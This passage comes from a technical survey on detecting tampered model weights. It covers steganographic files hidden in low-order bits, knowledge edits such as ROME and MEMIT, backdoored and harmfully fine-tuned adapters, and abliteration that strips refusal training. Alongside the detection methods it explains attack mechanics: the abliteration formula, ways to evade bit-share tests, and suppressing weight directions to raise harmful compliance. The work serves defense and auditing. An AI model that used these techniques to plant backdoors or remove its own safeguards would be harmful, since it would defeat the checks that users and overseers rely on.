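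Some evidence suggests that BARE-AI generalises between bit-flip attacks. Its detection accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 93.8% when the researchers trained it on chosen flips and tested it on random ones. Both attacks reduce the network's own accuracy, though, so the result doesn't show that BARE-AI would detect tampering that leaves that accuracy intact.

### Files in low-order bits

An attacker can hide a file by replacing the lowest bit of each weight with one bit of the file. A billion weights can hold 125 megabytes this way, which is plenty of room for malicious software. The model file doesn't get any larger. The attacker usually needs a separate program to extract the hidden file, and that program may be easier for an examiner to find.

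The change to the network is tiny. About half of the weights already have the right lowest bit by chance, so they stay the same. In a 16-bit floating-point model, each of the others changes by 0.05% to 0.1%, and increases are about as common as decreases. The changes therefore act like random noise and typically shift a neuron's input by about 0.05% of its usual size.

SANAI provides indirect evidence that a model can carry this much hidden data. To protect the model, it stores an average of about 1.1 check bits per weight across the model, which would come to almost 140 megabytes in a model with a billion weights. In tests on small photographs with no bits flipped, the protected models matched the accuracy of the unmodified 8-bit models to two decimal places. An encrypted file of the same size should have a similar effect on accuracy.

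A detector that measures behaviour has almost nothing to detect in such a model. Suppose the noise builds up over many layers to 0.5% of each activation. A correlation of 0.6 between two neurons would then change by less than 0.01. With 1,000 test inputs, the sampling error is about 0.02, so the hidden file would affect the measured correlation less than the choice of inputs would. Trigger inversion would not help either, because the file doesn't make any input produce the attacker's chosen output.

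Inspecting the lowest bits directly works better, but only if they follow a pattern in clean models. The easiest case is a 32-bit model file converted from 16-bit weights. Each weight should normally end in a row of zeros, so a file hidden there is obvious. If the attacker hasn't encrypted the hidden file, the examiner can also extract the lowest bits in order and run an ordinary malware scanner on the result.

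Otherwise, the examiner can count how many weights have 0 as their lowest bit. Suppose the share is 50.02% in clean models. An encrypted file looks random, so if it fills the lowest bit of every weight, the share drops to 50.00%. The standard error of the share is 0.5/√n for n weights. With a million weights this is 0.05 percentage points, too large to detect a difference of 0.02. With a billion weights it is 0.0016, and the difference is about 13 standard errors. The test requires clean models to have very similar shares of zeros. An attacker who knows about the test could also encode the file to keep the share at 50.02%, with almost no loss of space.

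If the lowest bits of a clean model's weights are already uniformly random and independent of the other bits, an encrypted file can replace them without creating a detectable pattern. No practical detector that sees only the weights could then have an AUC above 0.5. Detecting the file would require an exact copy of the original model for comparison, or the base model if fine-tuning had left some layers frozen, because those layers should match the base model bit for bit.

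Even a reliable detector of hidden data would not show whether the data was harmful. It would flag a model protected by SANAI, and probably some models whose owners had watermarked the weights. An examiner without SANAI's key could not read its check bits and would have to ask the publisher to explain them.

Destroying a hidden file may be easier than detecting it. If the examiner replaces the lowest bit of every weight with a random one, no information remains from a file stored in those bits. This should affect the model's accuracy about as little as hiding the file did. A file stored in higher bits would survive, though, and randomising those bits would damage the model more.

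Fine-tuning is much less reliable for this purpose. Rahaman and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers for ten rounds after hiding SANAI's check bits in them. At the two lower training speeds, every check bit survived. At the highest, about 0.004% were wrong, few enough for ordinary error correction to recover a hidden file.

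## Detecting edited facts

A fact edit usually makes one strong change to a few weight matrices, whereas a hidden file spreads tiny changes across many weights. An examiner who knows which matrix was edited can often recover the new answer from its weights, and sometimes the old one too. It is harder to tell whether an unfamiliar model contains an edit at all, and the examiner can't tell from the weights alone whether the editor meant harm.

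### How an edit changes one fact

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes one word or word fragment at a time. Editing methods treat a weight matrix W in this part as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of activations that enters the matrix when the model has just read a subject's name, such as "Marie Curie". The matrix turns the key into a value v = Wk, which carries information about the subject to later layers. An edit changes W so that it returns a different value for one key.

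The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) returns the value (2, 0) for the key (1, 0), and the value (0, 1) for the key (0, 1). Adding 4 to the lower-left entry makes the rows (2, 0) and (4, 1). The first key now returns (2, 4) and the second still returns (0, 1), so the edit has changed only one association. It also changes the singular values from 2 and 1 to about 4.56 and 0.44. The squares of the new singular values add up to 21, the sum of the squared entries, and their product is still 2, the determinant.

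Keys in a real model overlap. In the example, the key (0.6, 0.8) returned (1.2, 0.8) before the edit and returns (1.2, 3.2) afterwards, so editing one subject can disturb others with similar keys. ROME, a widely used editing method from 2022, tries to limit this damage. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, write its change to the matrix as

ΔW = r kᵀ C⁻¹ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

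Here r is the new value minus the old one, and C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, usually a sample of Wikipedia. Including C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions common among ordinary keys. Multiplying ΔW by k gives exactly r, so the edited matrix returns the new value for k. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹, so the edit is rank-one.

Later methods make the change less concentrated. MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the changes to directions that the sampled keys don't use. MEND instead trains a second network to predict the weight changes that will produce the new answer.

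### Identifying edits with the original weights

An examiner who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and analyse the difference, ΔW. If someone edited N facts in one batch with MEMIT, ΔW normally has rank N, so the number of non-zero singular values gives the number of edits. In practice, saving the weights at low precision slightly changes every entry, so the examiner would have to count only the singular values that stand out from the rounding error.

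The weight difference ΔW also identifies the subjects of the edits. For a ROME edit, multiplying ΔW by C cancels C⁻¹, so each row of the result is a multiple of the key k. The examiner can run candidate names through the original model, record their keys and look for one that points in the same direction as the rows. The exact wording of the edited sentence matters little, because a subject's key varies little between sentences.

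Sun and colleagues tested this on three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, editing 10 to 100 facts at a time with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. On average, they identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects from a candidate list that included the right names. They then ranked possible sentence templates by how much more certain the model's predictions had become after editing. The correct template was among the top 20 for 94% to 99% of subjects in one dataset and 55% to 90% in another.

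They present the method as a privacy attack, since a company might edit a model to remove personal data, but they note that auditors could use it too. An editor can make the method less accurate by mixing the keys of unrelated subjects into the update. This hides which subjects changed, but the difference between the original and edited weights still has a low rank, so an examiner with the original model would still see signs of an edit.

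### Naming the new answer without the original weights

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much an examiner can learn from the edited matrix without the original matrix or the edited sentence. Their method, EditScope, gives the model the same five meaningless tokens every time, so the edited matrix is the only input that changes. The researchers insert one edited matrix after another and train the other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the answer each edit introduced.

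The training set had 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations, such as a person's native language or the location of a headquarters. The test set had new edits from the same relations and from 11 unseen ones. The table gives the results for ROME and those of a separate method for undoing edits.

| Model | New answer named, familiar relations | New answer named, unseen relations | Original answer restored | Edit still present after reversal |
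|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) that the original ROME code sometimes makes oversized changes that ruin the model, and they introduced a corrected version, r-ROME. Tracing was almost as accurate with r-ROME, at 88.5% to 99.7% on familiar relations and 85.5% to 99.7% on unseen ones, so EditScope's success doesn't depend on the fault in the original code.

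The results varied much more between editing methods. EditScope identified over 99% of the answers inserted with MEND. For MEMIT, it identified 91% on Qwen2.5 but only 66% on Mistral, and for AlphaEdit fewer than 3%, even though Youssef and colleagues had trained it on AlphaEdit edits. They think AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the weights. Sun and colleagues could still identify the subjects of AlphaEdit edits because they had the original model, so a reference model is especially valuable for detecting AlphaEdit edits.

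To use EditScope, an examiner needs hundreds of example edits made to the same model with the same method. Because EditScope is trained only on edited matrices, it also outputs an answer for a clean matrix, so the examiner would need other evidence of an edit before trusting the result.

Youssef and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the edited fact's relation from the edited matrix. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 3% for guessing.

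### Undoing an edit

The reversal method assumes that the edit dominates the matrix's strongest directions. It splits the edited matrix into directions ranked by singular value and removes the strongest few. In the small example, removing the direction with singular value 4.56 leaves a matrix with rows (0.08, −0.39) and (−0.04, 0.18). The key (1, 0) now returns about (0.08, −0.04), so the 4 that the edit added is gone. Most of the original 2 is gone too, because the example has only two directions. A real matrix has thousands and can lose a few with much less damage.

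On GPT2-XL, removing one direction restored the original answer for 87% of ROME edits. On Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several directions, removing one restored only 5%, but removing 15 restored 80%. Youssef and colleagues counted an answer as restored if the model's next word or word fragment matched the original model's. The reversed Llama 3 models did about as well as the edited ones on six language tests.

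The next table gives the best results for other methods and for larger numbers of edits. A dash means the researchers report no result for that combination.

| Method and model | One fact | 1,000 facts at once | 1,000 facts in batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 74% | – | – |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71% | – | – |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | – | – | 81% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% | 59% |
| MEMIT, Mistral | 75% | 67% | – |
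| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 55% | 47% | 49% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 64% | 63% | 62% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the number of directions to remove by checking which number gave the best result. An examiner without the original answers couldn't do this. The choice hardly matters for ROME, where results level off after about ten directions, but it matters much more for AlphaEdit. Reversing a single AlphaEdit edit on Llama 3 worked best with 2,162 directions removed from each edited matrix, more than half of the total.

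Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old answer is recoverable because ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact instead of erasing it. In GPT2-XL, a ROME edit made the signal from the edited layer about 35 times as strong as normal. Later attention layers responded too strongly to that signal, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as before.

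To test whether different edits work in the same way, the researchers looked for one set of weights that would reverse many edits when set to zero. They used training to select a separate set for each combination of model and editing method, zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited matrix. On edits outside the training set, the model went back to preferring the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. Blocking the same weights while ROME was making an edit cut its success rate from 98% to 38%.

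This suggests that edits to unrelated facts share a signature that a detector could learn. But Holmov and colleagues did not build such a detector or check whether clean models ever show the same pattern. They also studied only ROME and MEMIT, so edits made with AlphaEdit or MEND may not share the signature.

### Deciding whether a model contains an edit

Youssef and colleagues tried two ways of telling edited weights from unedited ones. The simpler one measures how closely the rows of a weight matrix point in the same direction. A rank-one edit adds a multiple of the same vector to every row. If most of the multiples have the same sign, the edit shifts most rows in the same direction, which raises their average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular).

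In GPT2-XL, editing raised the average similarity at least 60-fold, from about 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation. The edited matrix also stood out from the unedited matrices in other layers, so an examiner could use this test without the original model. The test also worked on GPT-J but failed on Llama 3, where about half of the multiples were positive and half negative, so their effects cancelled out.

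The other test removes between 0 and 15 of the strongest directions and counts how many different continuations the model gives for each of 100 random Wikipedia passages. The continuations should vary more if the matrix has been edited, because its strongest directions then contain something unusual. With ROME edits, the average count rose from 1.37 to 2.46 on GPT-J, but only from 1.36 to 1.84 on Llama 3.

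These averages don't show how many clean models a given threshold would flag. The clean examples were the original weights of the same models, so the test may also flag legitimate fine-tuning. If the examiner had to test every layer of a 32-layer model, and each layer had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 28% of clean models would have at least one layer flagged.

### Detectors that need a list of suspect facts

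The same four researchers had earlier built a detector that checks one fact at a time. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), they gave an edited model the start of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and recorded the final layer's activations and the 1,000 highest next-word probabilities. A classifier trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts then predicted from these whether the fact had been edited. This works because models often assign unusually high probabilities to edited facts.

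The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of edited facts that the detector flags with the share of flagged facts that were edited. A perfect score is 100, and guessing gives about 50. MALMEN is similar to MEND but edits many facts at once.

| Editing method | Training and test facts from the same dataset | Training and test facts from different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98 | 83–91 |
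| MEMIT | 74–89 | 70–77 |
| MEND | 54–81 | – |
| MALMEN | 62–76 | 7–64 |

For the last column, the researchers also tested the detector on a fine-tuned version of the model used for training. Fine-tuning alone made little difference, so the change of dataset probably caused most of the decline. At the lowest score, 7, the detector missed nearly all the edited facts.

These tests all assumed that the examiner knew which editing method to train for. Mao, Lin and colleagues applied the same approach to GPT2-XL in *EditRisk-Bench* (May 2026), a benchmark of malicious edits. They detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy but concluded that such detectors do not generalise well to unseen editing methods. Trojan detectors trained on one kind of backdoor have the same problem.

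A bigger obstacle is that the examiner must supply the suspect facts. An examiner might check a few thousand claims about medicines or political leaders, but can't check every fact stored in a model. The method is most useful when someone has already noticed a strange answer and wants to know whether it came from an edit or from the original training data.

### Malicious edits in ordinary tests

General tests of ability are unlikely to reveal an edit. EditRisk-Bench covers false facts, biased statements and edits that lead to unsafe answers. After Mao and colleagues used ROME to insert misinformation into Llama 3, the model's score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.2% to 61.1%, and its score on mathematics problems stayed at 99.6%.

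The side effects were much clearer on questions chosen to check whether unrelated knowledge survived. Only 42% of Llama 3's answers to these questions stayed the same after ROME edits, and 37% after MEMIT edits. An examiner with the original model could therefore look for groups of changed answers, even without knowing which fact someone edited. Without the original, the examiner would find it hard to tell these changes from ordinary mistakes.

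Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), is also an unreliable sign of editing. Holmov and colleagues found that single ROME edits raised GPT2-XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, but editing 1,000 facts with MEMIT raised it only to 17.9.

Some methods leave the original weights unchanged. WISE, one of the methods in the benchmark, stores new facts in added memory, and on Llama 3 it did not change any unrelated answers. Examining the original weight matrices would miss such an edit, but comparing the model's layout with the published design should reveal the extra memory.

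### When an edit is an attack

Researchers developed fact-editing methods to correct outdated facts. Youssef and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer for the chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. An attacker could use the same method to insert a false name. Both changes would be rank-one edits to the same matrix, with the same key for the subject and a different new value, and the edit formula does not depend on whether the new answer is true.

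ROME inserted all of the false facts into Llama 3 in one set of benchmark tests and all of the real-world updates in another. Mao and colleagues list the real-world updates under misinformation.

*Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) tests classifiers on five types of harmful edit and one type of harmless factual edit, and reports reasonable performance across four models and three editing methods. Classifying edits by content could help identify insults or other toxic material. But a false claim about a company's headquarters would probably look like a correction, so the examiner would have to check it against a reliable source.

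Even a false statement doesn't prove malice, because the editor may have made a mistake. Records of who made the change and what they said they had done would be stronger evidence. A publisher could release a signed list of corrections with each update, and an examiner with the previous version could compare the list with the change in the weights. If the publisher declared ten corrections but the change had twelve strong directions, the examiner could ask about the other two. Sun and colleagues propose this kind of audit to confirm that an update contains only the claimed corrections.

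Such records are rarely available. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the risks of editing, that model-sharing sites don't check whether an uploaded model is the result of the changes its uploader describes. Reese and colleagues also recommend checking where a model came from instead of relying on detectors alone.

The pattern of edits and their wider effects could also be evidence of an attack. Several undeclared edits that all favour one company would be hard to explain as routine maintenance. The position paper describes experiments in which inserting one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 increased most other kinds of bias, and inserting an unethical answer made a model more likely to give unethical answers on other topics. An examiner who finds a suspicious edit should therefore test the model's behaviour well beyond the edited fact.

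A buyer can reject a model without proving that an edit was malicious. If the supplier can't explain the edit, the buyer has no good reason to trust the rest of the weights.

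## Detecting harmful training that leaves no trigger

An attacker can make a network misbehave on ordinary inputs by training it on bad examples. This leaves no trigger for a detector to reconstruct, and the training may change every weight slightly, whereas a fact edit alters only a few matrices. An examiner who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect network's and look for a pattern in the difference. The pattern should be clearest when the bad examples have a lot in common.

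### How retraining changes the weights

Training adjusts a weight matrix in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on one or more examples. Let x be the activations that enter the matrix for one example. Let g be the gradient, the direction in which changing the matrix's output would increase the error fastest. In the simplest form of training, T steps on one example at a time change the matrix by

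ΔW = −η (g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + g_T x_Tᵀ)

where η is the step size. Each term is a rank-one change. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that if x stays the same at every step, the total is rank-one too. With varied examples the total acts in many directions, but whatever the terms share builds up faster than the rest. Suppose 100 terms each have a shared part of size 1 and an unrelated part of size 3. The shared parts add up to 100. The unrelated parts point in random directions, so they add up to only about 3 × √100 = 30.

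This gives a rough idea of what each attack should do to the weights.

| Attack | Where the weights change | Likely pattern in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy | Every trained layer | Many weak directions if the wrong labels are random; fewer and stronger ones if the bad examples share an added pattern |
| Poisoning that misclassifies one chosen case | Every trained layer, by very little | A few unusual terms among thousands of ordinary ones |
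| Tuning towards a narrow harmful behaviour | Every trained layer, or an adapter | A few strong directions, because the examples share a topic or style |
| Removing safety training by fine-tuning | Every trained layer, or an adapter | A shared shift away from refusing, mixed with whatever else the examples teach |
| Removing safety training by direct editing | Matrices in many or all layers | One or a few directions in each matrix |

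### Weight-difference analysis

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, looks for the strongest directions in the difference. If the same activations a enter the base model's matrix and the fine-tuned one, the two outputs differ by ΔW a. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

An input of size 1 along vᵢ produces an extra output of size σᵢ along uᵢ. The earlier fact edit that added 4 to a matrix's lower-left entry has σ₁ = 4, v₁ = (1, 0) and u₁ = (0, 1).

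WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any new conversation whose similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

The false positive rate falls as the number of ordinary conversations grows. A new ordinary conversation has a 1 in n chance of scoring the highest of n conversations on a given direction, and the same chance of scoring the lowest. The false positive rate is therefore 2/n for one direction and at most 2t/n for t directions. With 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this upper bound is about 5%. The measured rates were lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to be extreme in several directions at once.

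The table shows how often WeightWatch flagged conversations that contained a trigger or touched on an "unlearned" topic, one the model had been trained to forget or avoid.

| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Relevant conversations flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in five adapters | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors from fine-tuning all weights | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
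| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and hacking knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
| Blocking harmful answers | 95% | 0.9% |

The unlearning results are more relevant to triggerless attacks, because any question about the topic brings out the changed behaviour. They also vary more, from 36% to 95%, so the training method can matter as much as the change in behaviour.

The 67% result came from an adapter whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan blame the low rate on how common these words are in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a new adapter with rare trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation. Detection also depended on the quality of the attacker's training data. In an earlier version of the full fine-tuning experiment, poor data made the models incoherent, and WeightWatch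 flagged only 56% and 73% of conversations for two of the three trigger types. With better data, these rates rose to 100% and 93%.

WeightWatch flags individual conversations rather than whole models. Every fine-tuned model has some strongest directions, so an examiner still has to find out what they respond to and decide whether that is harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three popular chat models this way. They ran a million conversations through each model and had another language model summarise the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring ones for each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

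However, a topic can appear in the training data without producing a direction. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data may not change a model's behaviour. The conversations must also include the relevant topic to reveal a harmful change. A collection with no medical questions would not show that someone had trained the model to give dangerous medical advice.

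The strongest directions can also control behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan suppressed some of them in the model trained to block harmful answers and added a short prefix to each request. This raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 9.6% to 82.1%. An attacker with the versions of a model from before and after safety training could therefore use the same analysis to undo that training.

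### Traces of narrow training in activations

Narrow fine-tuning can also affect a model's activations on text unrelated to the training topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. They took the difference in activations at the middle layer and averaged it across the texts, separately for each of the first five words or word fragments. If fine-tuning adds the same shift b to every text, plus a part that varies randomly from text to text, averaging leaves b intact and shrinks the random part by a factor of √10,000 = 100.

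The researchers then turned the average difference into words. One method inserts it into a short prompt and records which words the model predicts next. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Another method adds the difference to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions, which pushes the answers towards the training topic.

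The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent received the words and altered answers, and could send five prompts to each model and its original. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about the activations did so in 39%.

Only six of the 33 models had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. This kind of training can make a model behave badly on other subjects too. The agent recognised bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six without sending any prompts. Most of the other models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about harmful tuning.

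The traces also reveal the topic of the training more readily than its intent. A model trained on sound financial advice would probably also produce words such as "stocks" and "investments". To estimate a false positive rate for detecting harmful tuning, researchers would need pairs of models trained on good and bad advice about the same subjects.

An attacker could weaken the traces by making the training data more varied. In tests on models trained to believe false facts, adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score fell below the level needed to identify the broad topic. In some models, the extra text also weakened the false beliefs. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that their method mainly detects overfitting to narrow data.

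*CANARY* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which only 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning examples are harmful. It argues that raw weight differences are too noisy to interpret on their own, and compares activations instead. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into simpler features, filters out changes in style and keeps those related to safety. According to *CANARY*, harmful training changes the activations in a recognisable way even when the model's answers look normal.

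### Detecting the removal of safety training

Anyone with a chatbot's weights can try to remove its safety training by fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies with dangerous requests. Another method, known as abliteration, edits the weights directly. The attacker compares the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a "refusal direction" r of length 1, and then changes each matrix W that writes to the model's shared activations:

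W′ = W − r rᵀ W

If W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and r is (0, 1), the new matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so its output no longer has a component along r. The change to each matrix is rank-one, always with output direction r. An examiner with the original model could therefore look for the same direction in the weight differences of many layers.

This kind of edit should leave evidence that an examiner can find without a reference model. Because rᵀW′ = 0, none of the altered matrices produces any output along r, and the matrices of an ordinary trained model would be unlikely to all lack the same output direction. Checking for a shared missing direction would work only if the edit is exact, since further fine-tuning could restore some output along r.

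Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measures activations instead. The scanner runs 16 pairs of similar requests through the model, such as one about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the two groups' average activations and calculates

separation = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and s is the typical spread within each group. For example, averages of 7 and 3 with a spread of 1 give a separation of 4, which passes because it is above the threshold of 3.5. If the original model is available, the scanner also checks that the direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original model's direction and that the separation has changed by less than 20%.

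Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and also gave each one 20 harmful requests. The table shows six of the models. Dolphin and DarkIdol were fine-tuned to be uncensored.

| Model | Separation | Similarity to the official model's direction | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, official | 5.67 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
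| Gemma 2 9B, official | 4.66 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Dolphin 2.9, based on Llama 3 8B | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| DarkIdol, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Preserved | 97% |

The separation test flagged three of the five abliterated or uncensored models and missed the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol. Messenger counts the Gemma model as detected by the comparison with the original. But at the layer the scanner would normally use, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell to 0.70 in some middle layers, so the scanner would have to check more layers to catch this model.

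Neither check detects DarkIdol, probably because the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refuses the harmful ones. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning may have changed only how the last part of the model turns this distinction into an answer.

The official Mistral 7B Instruct model also failed the test, with a separation of only 1.39, and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The warning was useful because the model was unsafe, but it was not evidence of tampering. Messenger's collection had no harmless fine-tunes of the official chat models, so it can't be used to estimate how often legitimate changes would cause an alarm.

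The measurements are imprecise. When Messenger repeatedly resampled the 16 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals for the separation had a median width of 3.4, nearly as large as the pass mark. When each of the 14 models was left out in turn, a threshold set on the other 13 classified it correctly in 10 cases (71%).

Sending harmful requests worked better than the scan on these models. All five abliterated or uncensored models complied with at least 82% of the requests, while six of the seven official chat models complied with no more than 57%. This test took two to three minutes per model, while the scan took 10 to 40 seconds. Activation tests may still be useful if an attacker has trained the model to refuse well-known test requests and comply with other harmful ones.

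*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) is a larger study that combines activations with weight differences. It covers 273 models, including harmless fine-tunes and merged models that could easily cause false alarms. It measures how much the gap between activations on harmful and harmless requests has changed from the original model, and uses WeightWatch to measure how much of the weight change lies in a few directions. The activation measurement misses attacks that remove several refusal directions. The weight measurement catches these attacks but also flags too many harmless low-rank edits, such as those that correcting a fact might produce.

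Together, the two measurements reached an AUC of 0.95. On a model family held out of tuning, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and the share of harmless models it passed) was 89%. This is strong evidence that a detector for removed safety training can work on new model families. But if its error rate were the same for harmful and harmless models, it would flag about 11% of the harmless ones.

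### Separating harmful tuning from ordinary tuning

Someone who downloads an adapter needs to know whether the change it makes is harmful, not just whether it is large or concentrated. Merenciano and colleagues' 20-feature detector labelled every test adapter correctly, but the test set included no unseen attack types and no adapters tuned to behave harmfully without a trigger.

The detector may partly depend on the backdoors' fixed output, "HACKED". In one Llama matrix, the strongest direction of heavily poisoned adapters pointed towards words related to this output. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the first related word ranked about fifth on average, but with 1% poisoned, there was usually none in the top 20. Harmful tuning that teaches a model many different bad answers has no single output to detect.

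The features also do not capture the sign of a weight change. Replacing ΔW with −ΔW reverses an adapter's effect on the matrix's output but leaves the singular values, norm and kurtosis unchanged. All 20 features would therefore be identical for an adapter that strengthens refusal and one that weakens it through the exact opposite weight change. Training would rarely produce exact opposites, but a detector needs some information about the direction of the change to reliably distinguish adapters that strengthen refusal from those that weaken it.

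In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested features that include direction, using 38 adapters for one Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Some came from training that rewarded the more harmful of two answers, and others from the same procedure rewarding the less helpful answer. The harmful adapters raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 27% on average.

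At the same number of training steps, the harmful and unhelpful adapters changed the weights by the same amount. In a pilot with six adapters, measures of the change's shape separated the two kinds perfectly, but measures of its size did not (AUC 0.275). In the main experiment, a classifier that also compared each adapter's directions with those of healthy adapters scored 1.00. This suggests that the direction and shape of a weight change can reveal what the training rewarded.

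The evidence is thin, though. The main comparison had only five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The adapters within each group shared a random seed and training settings and differed mainly in training length, so the test adapters may have closely resembled those used to build the classifier.

Neither group represents ordinary tuning either. Paul included ten healthy adapters, and a classifier separated them perfectly from the rest. But the healthy adapters learned by imitating good answers, while the harmful ones learned by comparing pairs of answers, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the training method. A fairer test would train healthy adapters to prefer the safer answer, using the same method and settings as the harmful ones.

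Results on adapters made without training suggest the same problem. Paul made these by calculating a change from the model's activations and inserting it directly. A classifier built on trained adapters rated all of them healthier than every harmful adapter in the comparison, giving an AUC of 0.00. However, the inserted changes made the model produce incoherent text, so this failure may not carry over to working adapters.

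Language models can also look for signs of harmful tuning by reading weights as text. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, two adapters and asked which was malicious. One made a small chatbot lie or run a scam, and the other gave it a harmless personality. Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time if the cases were independent, but they reused two malicious and two harmless adapters, so Astra may have responded to quirks of those four. It never identified what the malicious adapters did.

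When the malicious adapter contained a backdoor instead, Astra was right in only 13 or 17 of 32 cases, depending on how much reasoning it used. Goworek and colleagues also tested a model with a backdoor added by further training, which made small changes spread across all the weights. Astra identified it in 7 of 10 runs, but guessing would do at least as well 17% of the time.

Sometimes researchers can't lawfully or ethically make harmful examples to train a detector. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes screening image-model adapters for child sexual abuse material without creating any. It trains detectors on harmless adapters that differ in permitted ways, such as the age of the people shown, and varies how the adapters are made so that the detectors are less likely to learn one training recipe. This approach could help detect other harmful tuning, but only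 if the harmless examples share the feature that makes the harmful ones recognisable.

### Poisoning that lowers accuracy or targets one case

The experiments with WeightWatch, activation differences and adapter features did not include poisoning meant to lower accuracy or make the network misclassify one chosen input. TrojAI's results don't cover these attacks either, since the programme was aimed at backdoors, according to Reese and colleagues. The best evidence so far comes from Dolatabadi and colleagues, who tested detection based on loops in neuron activity, but their poisoned networks were already so inaccurate that an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed them.

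A large test set can also reveal a much smaller loss of accuracy. If a clean network should classify 90% of images correctly, the standard error on 10,000 test images is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so a fall of one point is more than three standard errors. But the examiner has to know what accuracy to expect, and poor training can lower accuracy as poisoning can.

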